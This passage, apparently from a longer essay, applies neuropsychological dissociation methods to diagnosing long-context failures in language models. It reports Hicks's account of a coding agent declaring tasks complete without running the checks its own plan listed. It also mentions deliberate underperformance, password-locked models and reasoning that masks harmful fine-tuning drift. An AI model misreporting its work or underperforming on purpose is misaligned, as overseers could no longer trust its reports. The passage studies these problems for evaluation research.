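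Even then, moving text changes more than its position. Because of causal masking, the model can use more preceding text when it processes evidence placed later in the prompt. Trunk rotation, by contrast, leaves the light falling on the same part of the retina. A researcher with access to the model's internals can get closer to that by leaving every word in place and changing only the position the model assigns to it.

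Many models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in the activations. The angle grows with the token's position in the prompt. For one pair, the contribution to the attention score between a token at position *m* and an earlier token at position *n* is

*s* = *A* cos(*φ* + (*m* − *n*)*θ*),

where *A* and *φ* depend on the content of the two tokens and *θ* is a fixed angle. The full score adds up many such pairs with different angles. Changing *n* therefore makes a passage count as nearer to the question or farther from it, though the text stays the same.

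*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) used this method to bring the evidence closer to the question in Qwen2.5-7B. When researchers marked the evidence by hand, accuracy on the NoLiMa benchmark rose by 17.6 to 21.2 points at every length tested. On another question-answering task, it rose by only 2 points on average. Distance therefore explained much of the failure on NoLiMa but little on the other task.

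An automatic version, which used the model's own attention to choose what to bring closer, averaged within 1.2 points of the version with hand-marked evidence. The model had apparently already located much of the evidence but was not fully using it. But some of the gain may come from emphasizing the evidence rather than correcting its distance. Bringing an equally long irrelevant passage closer would be a suitable sham cue.

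### No healthy baseline and no stable patient

A clinician can compare a patient's visual field with that of healthy people, and knows that the patient could see normally before the stroke. Language models have no such normal range, and a model that performs poorly on evidence in the middle of a prompt may always have done so. The evaluator has to choose a comparison, such as the same model with the evidence at the end of the prompt, or the base model before further training. The first shows that the model can do the task under easier conditions, and the second can show that further training made it worse, but neither establishes what a model should be able to do.

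Deficits also change when developers replace a model. When solved problems surrounded the target in a 64,000-token prompt, MiMo-v2-Flash dropped 88 points and the newer MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped 32. On science questions in shorter prompts, the drop grew from 6 points to 22, although that change is less certain because there were 50 questions per condition. The newer model is also from a different product line, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an update.

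Patients' deficits also change. Nyffeler and colleagues cite figures of up to 43% of patients with neglect soon after a right-hemisphere stroke and 17% three months later. But a clinician can follow one patient through recovery. A new model may differ from the previous one in design, training data and default settings, so an evaluator can't assume that it has the same deficit in a milder form. A result applies to the version and settings tested.

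Self-reports are also less useful in language models. Most patients with hemianopia come to notice the loss, but truncation, the most similar failure in a language model, may leave no sign. The remaining tokens look like a complete prompt unless the text breaks off in an odd place, so the model may output a statement that it has read the whole document. That statement is weak evidence of awareness anyway, because training on human writing can produce it whether or not it is true.

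A model's statements about which text it needs can be tested. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) divided long texts into numbered segments and told models to state which segment they needed at each step. Software then hid the other segments until the model requested the full text again. Across 15 tasks, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points for one large model and 2.1 for another. The models could therefore usually identify the text they needed when told to, but this doesn't show whether they can recognize their own deficits.

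### Two meanings of attention

Attention in a model is a calculation, while in people it is a limited ability to select some things over others. Ho and colleagues point out that standard attention layers read the whole context again for every new token, whereas a person answering a question about a long document doesn't reread every earlier word. Because attention weights add up to one, a passage can gain weight only if others lose it. McIntosh described a similar competition between the two ends of a line in patients with neglect. But each layer of a model has many separate sets of weights, so a passage that receives little weight in one set may receive a lot in another.

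Human attention also depends on goals, including goals a person isn't currently thinking about. The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg uses "latent attention" for whatever keeps track of such goals and brings them forward when they become relevant. For example, a driver absorbed in conversation still notices when a child steps into the road. Hicks (2026) takes up this idea in *LLMs lack latent attention?* and suggests that language models lack such a mechanism.

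The suggestion comes from about three weeks of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Hicks found it very good at spotting errors and writing tests when told to. Without that instruction, it would write faulty code and declare the task complete without running any checks, even when its own plan listed them. This fits the definition of an unattended capability, because an instruction to test the code doesn't reveal where the errors are. It also resembles neglect as Riddoch and Humphreys saw it, in which deliberate attention is largely spared. However, Claude omitted a kind of action rather than one side of a scene or object.

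Hicks describes informal use of one system and gives no counts, so we don't know how often this happened. One simpler explanation than a missing mechanism is that training may have rewarded Claude more for finishing quickly than for checking its work. An evaluator could compare three prompts for the same program: one with only the task, one that adds that many people will depend on the program, and one that asks for tests. If Claude tested its code only when explicitly asked, that would support Hicks's suggestion. If Claude also tested its code when told that people would depend on it, it would have inferred the need for checks from a broader goal, which is what latent attention is supposed to make possible.

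## A dissociation test for language models and what its results would show

Researchers have tested language models with cues, sham cues, isolated evidence and repositioned evidence, but mostly in separate experiments with different questions. An evaluator could learn more by using all four on the same questions, because failures with different causes should respond to different changes. This combined test is only a proposal, although its parts come from published experiments.

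### Five versions of each question

The evaluator writes each item in five versions and scores them all the same way. Suppose the question is how much notice a tenant must give, and the answer depends on one clause in a 40-page lease. The no-evidence prompt contains only the question, and the standard prompt adds the lease. The cue prompt is the standard prompt plus a sentence saying that the answer depends on a clause in the section on renovations. The sham-cue prompt replaces that sentence with an equally long one about the lease's page numbering. The supplied-evidence prompt contains the question and only the relevant clause.

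If the test is about a skill, the last prompt supplies a method instead. For example, if an item asks whether a program has a flaw, the cue might tell the model to try unusual inputs, while the method would list the steps for choosing those inputs and tracing how the program handles them. Neither the cue nor the method should name the flaw.

The evaluator should also give the model the cue without the lease. If the score rises above the no-evidence score, the cue contains part of the answer and needs rewriting.

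The whole test is worth running both with reasoning on and with it off, because the setting can hide a difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to safety questions looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did. Because even meaningless text can change the answers, the cue needs a sham for comparison.

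### What each cause predicts

| Cause of the failure | Cue compared with sham cue | Supplied evidence or method compared with sham cue | What else could give this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost input | No gain | Gain | The cue was too weak, or the rest of the text interfered |
| Unused input or ability | Gain | Gain | The cue gave away part of the answer |
| Missing ability | No gain | No gain | The scoring rejected correct answers, or the model failed on purpose |

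Supplying the evidence can restore lost input, which a cue can't do. If the cue helps and the supplied evidence doesn't, the item is probably faulty. For example, the clause may use a term that the lease defines on another page.

If supplying the method improves a model's performance on a skill but giving the cue does not, another possible explanation is that the model lacked the method and learned it from the prompt.

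In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran an experiment similar to the cue condition. They adapted Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person works out the rules behind a grid of figures and fills in the empty cell. Hints about the patterns had no significant average effect on ten models in any of three formats. The researchers infer that the models' weakness is in abstract reasoning, not in knowing which patterns to consider. That may be right, but a cue would fail whether the ability was missing or the input was lost. On the image version, some models described features that weren't there, so they may have been reasoning about the wrong picture. Giving the models an accurate written description of each grid would help separate the two explanations.

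### Measuring how much a cue recovers

The evaluator can express the effect of the cue as a share of the improvement that was possible:

*R* = (cue − sham) / (supplied − sham),

where each term is the score with that prompt. An *R* near 1 means that the cue helped about as much as supplying the evidence, and an *R* near 0 means that it hardly helped. This differs from Xia's recovery ratio, which doesn't involve a cue.

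*R* has no useful meaning when its denominator is near zero. Suppose a model scores 41% with the sham cue, 43% with the cue and 44% with supplied evidence on 200 items. The denominator is the 3-point gain from supplied evidence, which has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. The resulting *R* of 0.67 would therefore be poor evidence of a strong response to the cue. One workable rule is to calculate *R* only when supplied evidence adds at least 10 points and the 95% confidence interval for that gain excludes zero. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the two gains separately.

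*R* is also an average. A value of 0.5 could mean that the cue fully corrected half of the correctable items, or that it made every item somewhat more likely to be answered correctly. Repeating each item several times would show which of these happened.

### An invented example

The scores below are invented. Two models answer the same 200 items in all five versions.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
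|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 12% | 12% |
| Standard | 42% | 42% |
| Sham cue | 41% | 41% |
| Cue | 72% | 43% |
| Supplied evidence | 80% | 80% |

Both models would score 42% on an ordinary evaluation, but the cue raised Model A's score by 31 points and Model B's by 2. The difference between these gains, called the interaction, is 29 points. *R* is 31/39, or 0.79, for Model A and 2/39, or 0.05, for Model B.

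To judge whether 29 points could be chance, the evaluator needs its standard error. A score *p* on *n* items has a squared standard error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the four scores in the comparison were independent, the squared errors would add up:

√[(0.41 × 0.59 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.41 × 0.59 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 200] ≈ 0.068.

That is 6.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 42 points.

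The scores aren't independent, because all four come from the same items. An item that is easy with the sham cue is usually easy with the real one too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each item first, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. The result depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If the cue corrects a share *g* of a model's answers and spoils a share *l*, the standard error of its gain is

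√{[(*g* + *l*) − (*g* − *l*)²] / *n*}.

Suppose the cue corrects 70 of Model A's wrong answers and makes 8 correct ones wrong, while for Model B it corrects 14 and makes 10 wrong. The standard error of A's gain is then 3.8 points, compared with 4.7 if the cued and uncued answers were independent, and B's is 2.4 compared with 4.9. If the items on which the cue changes A's answers are unrelated to those on which it changes B's, the standard error of the interaction is 4.5 points, and the interval narrows to about 20 to 38 points.

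Pairing can also raise the standard error. If the cue had corrected 60 of B's answers and spoiled 56, B's net gain would still be 2 points, but its standard error would be 5.4. That result would still be interesting, because a cue that changes more than half of B's answers clearly affects the model.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. If the evaluator asks ten questions about each of 20 leases, a model that misreads one lease may get all ten wrong. Miller recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and found it about three times as large once the calculation allowed for shared passages.

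Chance also affects individual answers. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each item several times reduces this variation. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, Miller calculates that two answers per item reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature setting to make answers less random, because that changes the behavior under test.

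### What Model B's result leaves open

Model B gained almost nothing from the cue and 39 points from supplied evidence, as we would expect if the input had been lost. But B could also have received the clause and failed to respond to the cue, like Karnath and Hartje's patient, who wasn't helped by a cue to the left. Supplying only the clause removes everything that competes with it, like showing that patient the left-hand item alone.

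A position-shift test can help decide. Suppose the software cuts off the beginning of each prompt, and the clause survives in 43% of the items. B would score 80% on those items and 12%, the no-evidence score, on the rest, for an average of 41%. Moving the clause to the end of the lease should then raise the score to about 80%, and moving it to the start should lower it to 12%. The cue would have had no effect because B was already doing as well as it could whenever it received the clause.

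If B instead scores about 41% wherever the clause is, cut-off text is an unlikely cause. The evaluator can ask B to quote the clause. If B can, the evaluator can try other cues, such as putting the clause in capital letters or repeating it at the end. A large gain from one would mean that the first cue was too weak. If none helps, the evaluator can change the surrounding text, as Zhang and colleagues did, to separate interference from the effect of length.

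### Trying the test on cases with a known answer

De Luca and colleagues could check the Brentano illusion test against perimetry. Evaluators have no equally established reference for language models, so they would have to build cases where they already know why the model fails.

A dissociation test could start with Kaplan's method. The first step is a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. The next step is to make deliberate changes of different sizes, called known doses, to learn how small a change the measurement can detect. If the measurement finds no change, the evaluator reports how large a change it could have missed. In a dissociation test, the null test would compare two different sham cues. If the model scored 8 points higher with one sham cue than with the other, a real cue would need to produce a higher score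 than both.

The evaluator can easily create lost input by deleting the clause from the lease without telling the model, first in a quarter of the items, then in half, then in three-quarters. The cue should fail on every item with a deletion, but supplying the clause should help.

To create an unused ability, the evaluator can train a model to use a skill only after a trigger, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with passwords. With the password as the cue and a random string as the sham, *R* should be close to 1. That would confirm that the scoring works, but not that evaluators can find a cue they don't know. A second group that doesn't know the password should therefore write its own cues for the same models. The share of password-locked abilities that this group finds is a more realistic estimate of the test's sensitivity.

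Test cases in which an ability is missing are the hardest to build, because the evaluator has to know that the model never learned it. One option is to invent a skill, such as translating an artificial language, and train two copies of a small model, including the skill in only one copy's training.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evaluator builds 60 cases of unused ability and 60 of lost input or missing ability. The test labels a case "unused" when *R* is at least 0.5, and "not unused" when *R* is lower or can't be calculated. If it labels 51 of the first 60 as unused, its sensitivity is 85%. If it labels 54 of the other 60 as not unused, its specificity is 90%. With so few cases, each figure is uncertain by 8 or 9 percentage points in either direction. The evaluator should choose the 0.5 cutoff using one set of cases and measure accuracy on another, or the test will look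 more accurate than it is.

As with the Brentano test, the reliability of a result depends on how common the condition is. A label of "unused" would be right 93% of the time if unused abilities caused 60% of failures, but only 68% if they caused 20%. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably varies between tasks.

Built cases are also likely to be more clear-cut than ordinary ones. A password-locked model is meant to show none of its skill without the password, whereas an ordinary model might use a skill on a third of the prompts that call for it. The evaluator could train several models, each to use the skill on a different share of prompts without the password, and check whether the test still detects the skill at higher shares.

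### When a difference only reflects difficulty

Even accurate scores don't show what produced them. Someone with an injured knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because running demands more of the knee. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses this example to explain why a single dissociation is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Neuropsychologists call a dissociation that arises this way a resource artefact.

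Model B's scores could be such a case. The cue prompt requires finding a clause in 40 pages, while the supplied prompt requires reading a paragraph. B may find clauses the same way A does, but less well.

A double dissociation is harder to explain this way. Suppose the cue helps only A, but when the evaluator raises the limit on input length, B's score rises from 41% to 78% and A's doesn't change. These results can't be explained just by one model being weaker or one change being more powerful.

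Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, explains why the exact definition matters, using a problem that Tim Shallice identified in 1988. If a single system supports two tasks, performance on the first may hold up until the damage is severe and then collapse, while performance on the second declines evenly. A patient with mild damage might score 90% on the first task and 70% on the second, and a patient with severe damage 10% and 30%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the second patient has more of the same damage and is worse at both. Excluding this explanation requires the first patient to be better than the second at one task and worse at the other.

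The same problem arises when comparing a large and a small model. If the large model does better on the first task than on the second, and the small model does the reverse but is worse than the large one at both, the pattern may come from overall ability alone.

Cutoffs can also create dissociations. If normal performance starts at 70%, a patient who scores 71% on one task and 69% on another appears to have one ability intact and one impaired. Crawford and Garthwaite proposed also requiring that the difference between the two scores be unusual compared with the differences in healthy people. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* tested this with simulated data and found that the conventional rule often detected a dissociation in healthy people, while the rule with the added requirement seldom did. Evaluators make a similar mistake when they find a significant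 cue effect in one model but not in another and conclude that the models differ. Gains of 9 and 5 points, each with a standard error of 4, fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold. The right test is of the interaction, which here is the 4-point difference between the gains. Its standard error is 5.7 if the gains are independent, so the difference is not significant.

In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern called a reversed association. Between one pair of conditions, scores on two tasks rise together, while between another pair one score rises and the other falls. If both tasks relied on a single process, and each score either always rose or always fell as that process strengthened, the two patterns could not both occur. But Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence* that a reversed association doesn't prove that two processes are independent, contrary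 to Dunn and Kirsner's claim. Suppose a task's score is the sum of contributions from two processes, where the first contributes *p* and the second −*p*². The score, *p* − *p*², rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls, although the second process depends entirely on the first.

The assumption that more of a resource never hurts is doubtful for language models. When Haznitrama and colleagues turned off reasoning in four models, accuracy improved on the multiple-choice text version of the matrices, and results were mixed on the other two versions. If extra reasoning can help on one task and hurt on another, a single cause could produce a reversed association between the two tasks.

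### Double dissociations without separate parts

Some brain-damaged patients read concrete words such as "bed" better than abstract ones such as "fact," and others read abstract words better. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites one patient who read 67% of concrete and 13% of abstract words, and another who read 36% of concrete and 55% of abstract words. Researchers have traditionally concluded from such cases that the brain has a separate component for each kind of word.

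Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found the same pair of deficits in a small artificial network that had no separate component for either kind of word. Damage to the connections from letters usually hurt performance on abstract words more, while damage to the connections that refine a word's meaning usually hurt performance on concrete words more. The network used the same parts for both kinds, but concrete words had more features of meaning and so depended more on the refining connections.

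Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler design with only two sets of connections. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Removing connections between letters and meaning usually hurt performance on abstract words more. But at every level of damage, it hurt performance on concrete words more in some networks, so damage in a single place produced both deficits.

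A double dissociation traditionally requires only one patient of each kind, but among 100 randomly damaged networks, some will depart from the average in each direction. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that the apparent double dissociations in its own network are just the two tails of a bell curve. An evaluator who tests 50 models on cues and length limits, then reports only the two with the most opposite results, could easily end up with a meaningless double dissociation. Testing those two models again on new items would reveal this, because differences due to chance shrink on retesting.

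Bullinaria defends part of the traditional view. In a very small network, one unit can contribute so much to an answer that it acts like a separate component, and removing it has erratic effects. As Bullinaria added units, the double dissociations caused by random damage became single ones, and the patterns the network had learned best survived longest. Plaut's result was different because damage in two places had different typical effects, and Bullinaria considers the remaining disagreement to be about what counts as a module. Language models are much larger than these networks, so erratic effects from single units should be less of a concern, but testing too few items still produces noise.

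Davies takes a simpler counterexample from Shallice, involving visual field loss. One patient may see at 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15, and another may see at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, but nobody would conclude that the brain has separate systems for 9 and 15 degrees. Likewise, if one model misses evidence early in a prompt and another misses evidence late in it, this doesn't show that models have separate mechanisms for early and late text.

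The inference from patients also relies on assumptions that Davies traces largely to Alfonso Caramazza. One is that damage removes parts of the mind without causing the rest to reorganize. Another is that all healthy people have the same basic mental structure, so that two patients can provide evidence about one system. Models A and B may not share a structure. A difference between them can show that their failures have different causes, but it is weak evidence about how either model is organized. To study how one model is organized, the evaluator should compare that model's performance on different tasks.

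Double dissociations can still be useful evidence. Davies argues that they support a theory when it explains them better than its rivals do, as with evidence elsewhere in science. In the 1960s, the leading theory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient H.M., who could repeat digits but not form lasting memories, fit that theory. Then Warrington and Shallice described K.F., who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The theory had implied that this was impossible. The two cases were persuasive because they contradicted a specific rival. In the dissociation test, the rival is that B is just a weaker version of A, and a change that helps only B is evidence against it.

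### One general ability or several

The rival explanation is serious because models differ greatly in overall strength. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so when two models differ on a task, the most likely reason is that one is better in general. Comparing models with similar overall scores, or different prompts within one model, reduces this problem.

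The general factor doesn't show that models have a single mechanism inside. Scores could rise together because developers who spend more on training improve many separate abilities at once. The analysis also compares different models, whereas the dissociation test measures how one model's score changes between prompts.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, report what looks like a split between two abilities. They gave psychological tests to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024. The models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, compared with about seven for a typical person. But they did poorly on the flanker task, which requires responding to the middle letter in a row and ignoring the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, the models were right 40 to 60% of the time, while people are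 right on 93 to 96% of trials.

Models do better than people at one task and worse at the other, so a simple difference in overall ability can't explain the results. But people and models are structured differently, and the crossover doesn't show that memory and attentional control are separate mechanisms within a model. These models are also especially good at copying text from the prompt, and such copying may have little in common with human memory, in which the digits fade.

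The flanker failure was also largely reversible. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason before answering got 91% of the conflicting trials right, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 64% to 99% with reasoning, so it probably already had the ability to pick out the middle letter. The Llama comparison is less clear, because the reasoning version had undergone further training.

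The card-sorting results show the risk of generalizing from a few models. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person has to infer from feedback whether to sort cards by color, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Most of the six models were right about 31% of the time, roughly what they would get by picking one of the three rules at random, while healthy adults average 77%. When de Langis and colleagues supplied a method by explaining a strategy in the prompt, the two largest models improved from about 31% to about 50%, but the smallest Llama did slightly worse.

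Haznitrama and colleagues gave a similar test to ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the three tests in the study, the models did best on this one, and several reached the human range. The two experiments used different scoring, so their numbers aren't comparable, but the older models' low scores evidently didn't reflect a fixed limit of language models.

In another test, Haznitrama and colleagues had people and models search boxes for hidden tokens. People had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, while models struggled even with the full history in the prompt. Adding a text description to the images raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. The researchers infer that the model already had the information but had trouble working with it. However, the text would also help a model that had misread the images and so lacked the right information. Reopening an empty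 box counts as a failure to keep track, but the model could also do this because it misread which boxes were open. Asking the model to list the open boxes in each image would help test this. If the list is right and the next move is still wrong, the model had the information but didn't use it.

### Damaging a model on purpose

Researchers can also create deficits whose location they know. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters by setting some of their weights to zero, one component and layer at a time. They compared the resulting text with 6,000 samples from people, most of whom had aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each sample for symptoms such as missing words or unclear meaning.

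Earlier studies reported that damaged models reproduce recognizable types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues found some resemblance but much larger differences. The damaged models got stuck repeating themselves in 43% of samples, compared with 11% for people. They had trouble finding words in 0.3% of samples, compared with 22% for people. In a smaller set labeled by human experts, 50 of 306 human samples fit a classic type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model samples did. A single matching symptom is therefore poor evidence that a model and a patient have the same kind of deficit, and the same caution applies to calling a model's failure neglect.

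The location of the damage affected which symptoms were more common. Damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, produced more vague, formulaic and off-topic text. Damage to the attention components produced relatively more problems with fluency and the form of words. But these differences were in proportion and did not amount to a clean double dissociation. At least one symptom appeared in 59% of responses after feed-forward damage and 57% after attention damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, which is broadly consistent with Bullinaria's argument about larger networks.

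Validating the dissociation test requires a model that neglects evidence but answers well once something directs it to that evidence. Researchers can lesion a model by damaging its attention weights directly, but broken words and halting sentences are not signs of neglect, and the damaged model may have trouble producing any answer at all.
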